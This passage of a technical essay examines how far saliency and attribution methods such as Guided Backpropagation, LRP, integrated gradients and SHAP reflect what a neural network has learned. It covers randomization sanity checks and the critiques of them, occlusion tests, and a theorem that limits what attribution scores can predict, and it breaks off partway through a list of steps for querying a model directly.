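Some filters miss the edge. For example, the filter $(1, 1)$ leaves every ReLU on and gives all the inner pixels a gradient of 2. For this row of pixels, the edge disappears only when $b$ and $a + b$ are both at least zero. If $a$ and $b$ are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, this is true of three filters in eight. A real layer has dozens of filters, so some of them will almost certainly mark the edge.

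An *edge detector* is a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes of brightness, using no classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps from Inception v3 for three pictures and found some of them strikingly similar. The most similar maps, by SSIM, came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had also changed least under randomization. Someone who already knows that the network answered "bird" will easily accept a bird's outline as the reason for the answer, even though an edge detector can produce that outline without any network.

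Convolution can't be the whole explanation, because plain gradients go through the same convolutional layers and still pass the randomization test. The small network is also unusual because its output adds up all the ReLUs with the same positive weight. In an ordinary network, the upper layers send back signals of both signs, so the contributions of different filters can cancel. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps" a similar principle applies to stacked convolutional layers.

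### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the picture itself becomes part of the map. Pixels of value zero always score zero, so a black background coded as 0 stays blank and the shape in front of it stays visible. *SmoothGrad* gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, where the product will never highlight the ball. An edge in the photograph can also appear in the product when the gradient has none there.

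To test how strong the effect is, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the same picture by two unrelated sets of random numbers in place of gradients. The two products were similar because the picture dominated both. The correlation can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose a large picture is half black (0) and half white (1), and every gradient is an independent random number, as likely to be positive as negative. The absolute rank correlation between two such products is 6/7, or about 0.86, because the black pixels tie for the lowest rank in both. If white covers only a fifth of the picture, like a thin digit on a black field, the correlation is 0.98. The signed correlation is zero in both cases. Integrated gradients showed the same combination of high absolute correlation and low signed correlation on photographs.

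Integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline $b$ instead of by the raw pixel value. For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ the derivative is $w_i$ all along the path, so

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\,w_i$$

With a black baseline and random weights, the map is the picture with every pixel multiplied by a random number. With a white baseline, white pixels would always score zero instead of black ones. The 2018 paper prints half the correct value, $(x_i - b_i)\,w_i/2$, because its integral contains an extra $\alpha$. The printed scores would break completeness, since they add up to only half of $f(x) - f(b)$. The error doesn't affect the argument, because halving every score leaves the map looking the same.

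*SmoothGrad* acknowledges that multiplying the gradient by the input makes sense if importance means a feature's contribution to the total score. In a linear model, a pixel of value zero contributes nothing. The blank ball misleads only viewers who take it to mean that the network doesn't need the ball.

*Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) describes the same problem in Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad, a method that discards weak signals during the backward pass and then multiplies the result by the input. In pictures of great grey owls, RectGrad failed to highlight dark areas even when they were highly relevant to the classification. The paper proposes dropping the final multiplication and keeping the noise reduction. But RectGrad's altered backward pass, which has other problems, would remain.

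### Guided Backpropagation recovers the picture

Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, yet its maps look more like the input than most. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain this with a network whose weights are all random. It has one convolutional layer with many filters, then a ReLU, then a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. For a small patch $y$ of the picture, the backward pass returns, up to scale,

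$$s(y) = \sum_i h(V_i)\,w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y > 0]$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th filter and $V_i$ is the weight that links it, at that position, to the class score. Plain gradients use $h(V) = V$. Guided Backpropagation uses $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$.

The argument treats the patch and the filters as arrows:

1. The condition $w_i \cdot y > 0$ removes every filter that points away from the patch, so those that remain all lean towards it.
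2. Guided Backpropagation gives each remaining filter a weight of zero or more. The filters' sideways components cancel on average, their components along $y$ add up, and the sum points in the direction of the patch.
3. The same thing happens at every position, so the overlapping patches together approximately reproduce the picture, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

The second step fails for plain gradients because the $V_i$ are negative as often as they are positive. The components along $y$ therefore cancel too, and Nie and colleagues prove that the map approaches random noise.

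*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) illustrates the idea with eight filters in two dimensions. Suppose the filters have length 1 and lie 45 degrees apart, and the patch is $(1, 0)$. Three filters, at −45, 0 and 45 degrees, have a positive dot product with the patch. If each has a weight of 1, they add up to $(2.41, 0)$, which points in the same direction as the patch. With weights of −1, −1 and 1, the plain gradient is $(-1, 1.41)$, which points 125 degrees away from the patch. Guided Backpropagation drops the two negative terms and returns $(0.71, 0.71)$, which is 45 degrees off. With more filters, its result would be closer to the patch's direction.

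Small filters make the recovery easy. Nie and colleagues estimate that, for a colour picture, at most on the order of a thousand 3 by 3 filters would bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced the picture better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, even though they had shrunk the fully connected network's picture to 64 by 64 pixels. DeconvNet, an older method that filters only the returning signal, produced noise in the random convolutional network but recovered the picture once they added max-pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

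With trained weights, the Guided Backpropagation map recovers only part of the image. Trained first-layer filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, an image network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. They loaded the trained weights up to a chosen layer and left all the layers above it random. The map kept changing as they added trained convolutional layers, but it looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

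Nie and colleagues conclude that these maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This slightly overstates the case for a trained network, because its lower layers determine which parts of the picture remain in the map. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for early layers. In their own tests, they still found Guided Backpropagation insensitive to the later layers, as the theory predicts.

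### Products of non-negative matrices

Another family of methods passes a "relevance" score from each neuron to the neurons below it, in proportion to their positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues call this the $z^+$ rule. If $h_i$ is the activation of lower neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight to upper neuron $j$, then

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{[w_{ij}h_i]^+}{\sum_k [w_{kj}h_k]^+}\; r_j$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and the final map is a long product of such matrices applied to a vector that selects the class.

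Sixt and colleagues proved that under mild conditions such a product converges to a matrix of rank 1, which sends every vector in the same direction. Suppose that at every layer the first upper neuron passes 80 per cent of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 20 per cent to the second, while the second upper neuron passes on 30 and 70 per cent. Start once from "cat", $(1, 0)$, and once from "dog", $(0, 1)$:

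| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 5 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.58, 0.42) |
| 10 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.599, 0.401) |

After ten layers the two explanations are practically the same. Each layer's output is a positive mixture of the matrix's two columns, so it always lies between them, and the range of possible directions keeps narrowing. Negative entries can prevent this. For instance, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ keeps "cat" and "dog" at right angles however often it is applied. Randomizing the top layers changes only the vector that enters the product. If the product has converged, the new vector can change the scale or sign of the map but not its pattern.

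The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues tested networks of realistic depth. They fed pairs of random relevance vectors into the backward pass of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, and measured how closely the two vectors in each pair aligned at the input. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, reached at least 0.99. In a VGG-16 example, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost identical.

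| Method | Do the maps converge? | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation, LRP with only positive contributions (α = 1, β = 0) | yes | theorem and measurement |
| PatternAttribution, LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | yes | mainly measurement |
| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | yes | measurement; the extra ReLU in the backward pass puts them outside the theorem |
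| DeepLIFT | no | measurement; positive and negative scores mix |
| Gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM | no | they rely on the true gradient or on the last convolutional layer's activations |
| LIME, SHAP | no | they use only the model's inputs and outputs |

An experiment with DeepLIFT supports this explanation. When Sixt and colleagues altered the method so that positive and negative scores could no longer mix, it converged too. Methods that don't converge can still be affected by the other causes. The basic form of LRP is nearly the same as gradient times input and doesn't converge, yet *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that this form's maps for a fully randomized VGG-16 still had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals.

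Some users of LRP apply the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the positive rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that randomization changes the resulting maps on VGG-16, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole regions, while the fine detail stays fixed. SplitLRP, a newer method from Zimmermann and Loho that is built on non-negative weights, has a similar problem. When they randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, its maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. They attribute this to gradients that explode because the matrices are non-negative, but convergence to a single direction would produce the same result.

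Zheng and colleagues object that the convergence theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation or RectGrad. Their explanation for the whole group is that every rule drops negative terms, and what is left lines up with the input. They also deleted weights from the top layers instead of randomizing them, keeping, for example, only 0.25 per cent of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps then lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues count this against the convergence theory, which they say implies that no change to the top layers would affect the maps. The result doesn't clearly refute the theory, because the theorem excludes matrices with all-zero columns, which deletion on that scale can produce. But it does show that maps that hardly change when the weights are randomized can still change when most of the weights are removed.

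## What does passing or failing the randomization test prove?

A map can fail the randomization test and still depend on some of the network's weights, and it can pass for reasons unrelated to explaining the network. Since 2018 critics have argued that the results depend on how researchers compare the maps, which pictures they use and which layers they randomize. The critics do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the model it explains, but they disagree with Adebayo and colleagues about what a similarity score shows about a particular method.

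### Signs and black pixels

The workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) started the dispute by reporting that networks with random weights produce much the same explanations as trained ones. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. They repeated the cascade on 50 handwritten digits from MNIST and traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis.

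One choice was to take absolute values before computing the rank correlation. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to 0.0. The other choice was to include black pixels, which make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST picture. Their attributions are always zero when the baseline is black, so they raise the correlation for any pair of networks. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the absolute values but left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply at the output layer and levelled off around 0.4.

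Multiplying by pixel brightness accounts for the remaining correlation between the trained and randomized networks' attributions. Multiplying the pictures by pairs of random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424, about the same as for the two networks.

They also drew positive and negative scores separately, and parts of a handwritten 8 visibly changed sign as the weights became random. The sum of all the scores also shrank towards zero, but rescaling each heat map to full brightness hides this. The shrinking sum is weaker evidence than the sign changes because the random weights came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 0.01, and weights that small may shrink the output whatever the method.

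Adebayo and colleagues took up these concerns in their later paper, which reports the correlation with and without signs. The two sides now largely agree on the numbers. They also agree that the visualization is a problem. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at the visualization rather than the scores, and that a careless visualization loses information. They add that they have not shown the methods to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown them to be untrustworthy.

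### The choice of task

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a faithful map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may well highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that we can learn nothing about the method from similarity between two such maps. They suspect the same is true of ImageNet, where many photographs show one object in the centre.

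They restate the test as a causal question: how much does the choice of network change the map? The task (the pictures and their labels) influences the map by two routes. It determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which pictures the researcher puts into the comparison. The task is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of one thing on another. The standard remedy is to compare the networks within each task $t$ and then average over the tasks the picture $x$ could have come from:

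$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 experiments correspond to using only the natural task for each dataset. But a picture of a zero could also belong to other tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld built some in which they knew what a correct map should show:

- They deleted the bottom half of a digit in half of the pictures and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones.
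- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. It got about 77 per cent right.

On all three tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps of the trained network looked clearly different from those of a random network. In the espresso example, the random network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso. Plain gradients did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

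Their evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, without similarity scores. It also does not refute the most damaging result about Guided Backpropagation, because they compare the trained network with one that is fully random or one that has not had the extra training, and never randomize the upper layers alone. Nie and colleagues had already found that trained lower layers determine which parts of a picture remain in a Guided Backpropagation map. A network that has learned to ignore baboons may suppress them in those layers, and the map would then reflect this. The new tasks therefore show that the method depends on some of the weights, but not that it would reveal a fault in the layers that tell one class from another.

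The type of data may also matter. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2021) compared Inception on photographs with BERT, a language network further trained to label sentences as positive or negative. It tested integrated gradients with and without the multiplier, $x_i - x'_i$. On photographs, removing the multiplier roughly halved the SSIM between original and randomized maps. On text, the attributions changed almost completely in both versions, with a median cosine similarity near zero. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and a word's attribution is the sum of their scores, so the positive and negative effects of the multiplier tend to cancel.

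Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that text maps are more sensitive to randomization than image maps. Part of the difference comes from the measures, because they used SSIM for photographs and cosine similarity for text. When they calculated rank correlation, it fell to about zero for both. The samples were also small, with main results from single examples and a check on ten. Their advice to compute the map with and without the multiplier, to see how much of it comes from the input, is still sound despite these limits.

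Lucatelli and colleagues add a control that the 2018 experiments lacked. They randomized their Earth-system network with five different seeds and compared the random networks with one another as well as with the trained one. Networks that have learned nothing may still produce similar maps, and comparing the random networks with one another measures how similar. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the random networks' integrated gradients maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's maps. The result held for 50 randomly chosen targets and for the 50 with the largest errors.

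### Noise lowers the similarity

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a map can pass simply because it is noisy. If two patches have the same average brightness, the formula for SSIM reduces to

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

Only the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ measures whether the patches vary together. Binder and colleagues prove that, among pairs of patches with given averages and a covariance of zero or more, the expected SSIM is lowest in absolute value when the covariance is zero, as it is for pure noise. They prove similar results for the rank correlation and for a normalized squared error. If the covariance can be negative, noise is not guaranteed to give the lowest value, but it still gives a very low one.

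Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, so that $c_2$ takes its usual value of 0.0009. Consider a method that draws the same faint outline of the picture for every network and then adds random speckle:

| Content of the two maps | Variance of each map | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outline, no speckle | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Same outline, unrelated speckle | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
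| Unrelated speckle only | 0.010 | 0 | 0.04 |

The outline does not depend on the model's weights in any row. The method fails the test completely without speckle but passes once enough is added, and a map of pure noise gets the best result.

Real gradient maps have some of this speckle. In deep ReLU networks, the derivatives vary from pixel to pixel almost like random numbers, an effect called *gradient shattering*. Binder and colleagues found that plain and integrated gradients had a normalized squared error close to 2, which is the value for two unrelated maps that average zero. Sensitivity to the weights, shattering or both could produce such a score, and the test cannot separate them.

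This objection weakens the evidence from a pass but not from a failure, since noise cannot explain why a map stays the same. It is consistent with Adebayo and colleagues, who never treated a pass as proof of quality, but it counts against the later practice of using their test to rank methods by how far their similarity scores fall.

Similarity measures can also miss real changes in the maps. After Angelakis randomized a whole medical-image classifier, its built-in maps kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals. Yet the rank correlation between image patches had turned negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Two smooth maps with no negative scores have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are.

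### What survives below the random layers

The other half of the case made by Binder and colleagues concerns failures. The early steps of a cascade randomize only the upper layers, so the network becomes

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

with the trained lower layers $\phi$ intact and random layers $g$ on top. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $f$ cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ does. A faithful map has to leave that pixel blank before and after randomization, and the shared blank areas make the two maps similar.

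In one test on VGG-16, everything up to layer 12 was kept and the rest was randomized with five different seeds. In the LRP maps, a person's hat, the outline of a fish and a flagstick stayed visible throughout, while skin, grass and the surface of a lake stayed blank. The same pattern appeared when the activations at layer 12 were explained without the upper layers.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues derive a formula that can be used to compare two groups of activations connected to the same neuron by random weights centred on zero. In one case, the groups are equally large and every member of one is at least ten times as strong as any member of the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time. With nine times as many members in the weak group, the figure is still only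 about 9 per cent. Regions that excite the lower layers will therefore usually stand out in the map.

In some networks, randomizing a layer hardly changes the output. ResNet-34, for example, has *skip connections*, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution near the top of this network and compared its scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with the original scores. On the three pictures they show, the two sets of scores remained strongly correlated. The LRP map also barely changed. They split it into the part that ran through the skip connection, which was practically the same as before, and the part that ran through the random weights, which had changed but was small. A method that produced a completely new map here would have been wrong.

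The ResNet experiment is the most convincing because it measures the output as well as the map, but its result does not carry over to a cascade that starts at the output layer. Hedström and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance, about 0.001, as soon as they randomized the first layer in a cascade. The lower layers still respond to a hat, but the hat's contribution to any class score is now arbitrary. A faithful map may therefore keep its blank areas, while the scores elsewhere should change in size and sign. Binder and colleagues make the same point when they insist on signed scores. They do not specify how similar a faithful map should remain, so we cannot tell whether a correlation of 0.8 after one step is too high.

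Their argument is also weak once every weight is random, because no learned features are left. Even then, the Guided Backpropagation map of a child's hand stayed virtually the same. *Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM on the grounds that some structure survives randomization, but it reports results for fully randomized networks, where that reason hardly applies.

### What occlusion tests can show

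Binder and colleagues investigated because two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly under randomization but well under *occlusion*, a relative of pixel flipping that covers whole patches of a picture. For each method, they took the 30 patches it scored highest, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, and replaced them with the same patches from a blurred copy of the picture. On average over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the model's score fell substantially faster with Guided Backpropagation and the LRP variants than with plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

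An occlusion test has one clear advantage over randomization because it examines the trained network that people will use, not a randomized one. The reverse procedure, *insertion*, starts with a blurred picture and restores the top-scoring pixels first. According to Sarpong and Commey, a faithful attribution should make the output rise quickly.

Both procedures feed the network artificial pictures, and the score may change because a picture looks strange. Blurring reduces this problem because it keeps the colours. However, it removes texture, so it affects a network that relies on texture more than one that relies on shape. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the altered pictures are partly implausible and that different replacements change the measurements. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), which uses perturbations to check explanations for consistency, reports that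 its results are sensitive to the size of the perturbation.

Like pixel flipping, occlusion gives a high score to any map that covers the object, even one from an edge detector. The comparison by Binder and colleagues does not include an edge detector, so it is unclear how much of Guided Backpropagation's lead comes from tracing outlines. The use of patches may also help Guided Backpropagation, because positive and negative scores cancel when averaged over a patch, which puts speckled maps at a disadvantage against smooth ones.

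*Remove-and-retrain*, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains new classifiers on pictures with pixels blanked out, so that such pictures are no longer unfamiliar inputs. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the procedure as removing the top-scoring pixels from the training pictures, training entirely new classifiers on what remains, and measuring how far accuracy falls as the removed share grows. The saliency method in the 2020 paper passed both this test and weight randomization.

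But with retraining, the test measures whether the removed features held information that the other features lack, not whether the original model relied on them. Suppose a lender's data contain monthly income and annual income, and its model uses only monthly income. A faithful attribution gives monthly income all the credit. If we remove that column and retrain, the new model will use annual income and predict just as well. Remove-and-retrain would count this against the attribution, even though the attribution described the original model correctly.

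### Two revised tests

Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the randomization test. Their *Smooth* version addresses noise. It adds random noise to the picture 50 times, averages the maps for the trained network, does the same for the randomized one, and only then compares the two averages. Their *Efficient* version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread out. The result is the relative increase after every weight has been randomized:

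$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

If a map's scores are at first split evenly between two bins and then spread evenly over eight, the entropy rises from 0.69 to 2.08 and $q$ is 2. The assumption is that a network that has learned nothing should produce a less orderly map.

Smoothing raised the similarity scores of gradient methods most and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation or the LRP variant that passes back only positive contributions. This supports the suspicion that noise had made gradient methods look better on the test than they are, but the effect is modest. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

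The order of randomization mattered more. When Hedström and colleagues randomized the layers from the input upwards, every method did better, including the two that had seemed almost unaffected by the weights. This fits the argument about surviving features, since this order destroys the learned features first. It also fits the finding that Guided Backpropagation depends on the lower layers. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

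Under the Efficient version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result. One reason to doubt this ranking is that a map of random numbers, included as a control, beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one form of LRP in some settings. Another is that entropy ignores position. If a map's bright spot moved from a child's growth plates to the hospital's label in the corner, and the scores were only rearranged, $q$ would be zero.

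Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests themselves. A reliable test should give stable results when the input or the weights change slightly and different results when they change drastically, and they combined these requirements into a score from 0 to 1. Over 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, the average scores were all far from 1, at 0.65 for the Efficient version, 0.62 for the Smooth version and 0.61 for the original. Each revision scored higher than the original in 12 of the 16 combinations, but often by less than the variation between runs.

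### What a pass and a fail license

Hedström and colleagues observe that every method they tested changed at least a little when the weights were randomized, so they all pass if the test only checks whether the weights matter at all. Binder and colleagues would limit the test to that check. Even Guided Backpropagation then passes, so this yes-or-no version is safe but not very informative.

A failure is more useful when researchers tie it to particular layers and a particular use. If a map stays the same while the upper layers become random and the class scores become meaningless, it is unsuitable for checking how those layers separate the classes. This conclusion holds for Guided Backpropagation despite all the objections, because the theory predicts the failure, and noise, signs and surviving features don't account for it. The method may still be useful for finding which regions excite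 the lower layers. The failure of integrated gradients is narrower and applies only to heat maps that discard the signs. Tests of either method should use pictures for which two different networks ought to produce different maps.

Passing the randomization test only qualifies a method for further tests, and a lower similarity score than another method's is not further evidence in its favor. Developers can also adjust a method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and LRP to account for the gradients for every class, not just the chosen one, and to zero out some pixels. Both modified methods pass, but the paper claims only that the change "possibly" improves the maps.

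If an attribution method passes the randomization test on a network that estimates a child's age from X-rays, we still don't know whether the network relies on the growth plates or on the hospital's label. To find out, a radiologist needs an attribution that predicts what the network would do if the label were removed. There is no agreed set of further tests. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

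## Can an attribution tell how the model would respond to a change?

SHAP and integrated gradients scores cannot, in general, be relied on to predict how a model would respond to a change in a feature. Both methods are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline, and a linear method treats the terms of an additive model separately. In a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as neural networks, the scores from any such method can be no better than guessing for predicting the effect of changing a feature.

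People often read attributions as if they predicted how the model would respond to a change. A loan applicant who sees a positive score beside "years in current job" will probably conclude that another year would help. A radiologist who sees a blank area over the hospital's label in a saliency map may conclude that covering the label would not change the age estimate.

### The user's question as a hypothesis test

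Bilodeau and colleagues treat this kind of reading as a hypothesis test. The user looks at the attributions for an input $x$ and decides whether a statement about the model's behaviour near $x$ is true. The statement might be that a slight increase in feature $j$ raises the output. This matters for *recourse*, the steps a rejected applicant could take to get a different decision. Or it might be that the output changes at all when the feature moves slightly, which someone would want to check if they suspected a hospital model of relying on patient ID numbers.

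Any rule for reading the scores, such as "answer yes if the score is positive", takes the attributions and returns yes or no. It may also toss a coin. Its quality depends on two numbers:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \min_{f:\ \text{statement true}} \Pr(\text{rule returns yes}), \qquad \text{specificity} = \min_{f:\ \text{statement false}} \Pr(\text{rule returns no})$$

Sensitivity and specificity here are each the minimum over all the models the user might be facing, so they measure what the rule can guarantee. In medicine, they are usually averages over patients. A rule that ignores the attributions and guesses yes 30 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and the two add up to 1 whatever the percentage.

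The theorem states that if the method is complete and linear and the class of possible models is rich enough, every rule satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A rule based on the scores can therefore trade missed effects for false alarms, as a coin can, but it cannot guarantee anything better.

### A model with one feature

A model with one feature shows why. Let the input be $x = 1$ and the baseline 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$, so SHAP and integrated gradients must give the same value.

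| Model $f(z)$ | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Behaviour near 1 as $z$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert z-0.5\rvert$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | rises |
| $-\lvert z-0.5\rvert$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | falls |
| constant 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | stays flat |
| $z-0.5$ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | rises |

The first three models have the same attribution, but one model's output rises, one's falls and one's stays the same. The rule "answer yes if the score is positive" misses the rise in the first model, so its sensitivity is 0. The rule "answer yes if the score is zero or more" catches that rise but is wrong for the second and third models, so its specificity is 0.

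The first and last models are identical for every $z$ above 0.5, so they respond identically to small changes around 1. Their attributions are 0 and 1 only because the models differ below 0.5, in the half of the range near the baseline. If the first model were three times as steep below 0.5, its output at 0 would be 1.5 and its attribution would be −1, although its output would still rise with $z$ at 1.

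The general proof works in the same way. For an additive model, completeness and linearity set the score of feature $j$ to $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the baseline. The user's question concerns $f_j$ only within some small distance of $x_j$. If part of the baseline lies further away, we can choose the values of $f_j$ there to produce any score. So for any model that makes the statement true, there is another that makes it false and has the same attributions. A rule based on the attributions therefore returns yes with the same probability $q$ for both models, so its sensitivity is at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1-q$.

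A model class is "rich enough" if it contains models that behave the same near $x$ but differently far from it. Piecewise linear functions have this property, and ReLU networks can represent them. Linear models don't, because a single coefficient sets each feature's slope everywhere.

The difficulty shown by the theorem arises because SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey, however, describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

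### Where gradients help

The gradient at 1 is correct for all four models in the table (1, −1, 0 and 1). It depends only on the model's behaviour at the input, so behaviour near the baseline can't alter it. The gradient is the right tool for predicting how a smooth model responds to a small enough change in its input, even though it fails completeness.

But a useful change is seldom that small. A model's output might rise until $z = 1.05$ and then drop steeply. The gradient at $z = 1$ would then be positive, even though raising $z$ by 0.2 would lower the output. LIME fits its slope over a wider neighbourhood, whose width the user sets. That slope can be used to estimate the effect of changes of up to 0.2 if the kernel width suits that range and a straight line fits the model reasonably well there.

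No attribution method used for recourse can always point to the helpful change and also vary smoothly from one input to the next, whether or not it satisfies completeness. Suppose a model approves applicants whose value of some feature is below 4 or above 6. The shortest way to approval is to lower the value for an applicant at 4.9 and to raise it for one at 5.1. A score whose sign gives the right direction must therefore change sign between these two nearly identical applicants. It either jumps or passes through zero, where it gives no direction.

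### Is the worst case typical?

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and a rule without one can still be right for most of the models people use. How often the scores mislead therefore depends on which models the user is likely to encounter.

A family of models small enough to work out by hand shows how much the setting matters. Take $f(z) = az + bz^2$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, and explain the output at $z = 1$. The slope there is $a + 2b$. If the baseline values have mean 0 and variance 1, the attribution is

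$$f(1) - \mathbb{E}f(Z) = (a + b) - b = a$$

and its sign differs from the slope's for 35 per cent of such models. If the baseline is the single value 0, the attribution is $a + b$ and the signs differ for only 10 per cent. Neither number says much about a credit-scoring network, because nobody draws its coefficients from a bell curve.

The theorem does not establish how often the scores are misleading for trained networks. Finding out would require comparing the attributions with how the networks' outputs change when their inputs change.

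### Restricted models and informed users

Another objection is that real models are not arbitrary. For example, some lenders require that the score never fall as income rises. If income is the only feature and the baseline is below the applicant's income, such a model can never produce a negative attribution, so the sign cannot mislead. But the applicant learns nothing new from the sign, because the requirement already fixes the direction. She also can't tell from it whether a small change in her income would change her score, since the score may have levelled off at her current income.

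The scores become informative under stronger restrictions on the model. If a user knows that the model is linear, she can recover a feature's coefficient exactly by dividing its SHAP score by the difference between the feature's value and its average, unless that difference is zero. However, someone who knows that a model is linear can usually read the coefficient directly.

Seeing the model's output as well as the scores for a prediction helps users less than it seems to. In the table above, the first two models have outputs of 0.5 and −0.5, but adding 1 to the second model gives it the same output as the first at both 0 and 1, and the attribution remains zero.

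Attributions for many inputs are much more useful. In the one-feature case, the score at each $z$ is $f(z) - f(0)$, so a plot of scores against $z$ reproduces the shape of the curve, including the rise near 1. Analysts often make such plots with SHAP. With several interacting features, however, each score averages over combinations of the other features, and the curve for one applicant may not match the pattern across applicants. Besides, anyone who can compute all those scores can also run the model at the same points.

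### Querying the model directly

Running the model is the alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They argue that the user should first define the task concretely, after which repeated evaluations of the model can outperform many of the more complicated attribution methods. For the applicant's question, the procedure could look like this:

1. Choose the feature, the size of the change and what counts as an answer, for instance "the score rises for at least 90 per cent of increases of up to two years".
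2. Draw many values from that range and run the model on each, with the other features held fixed.
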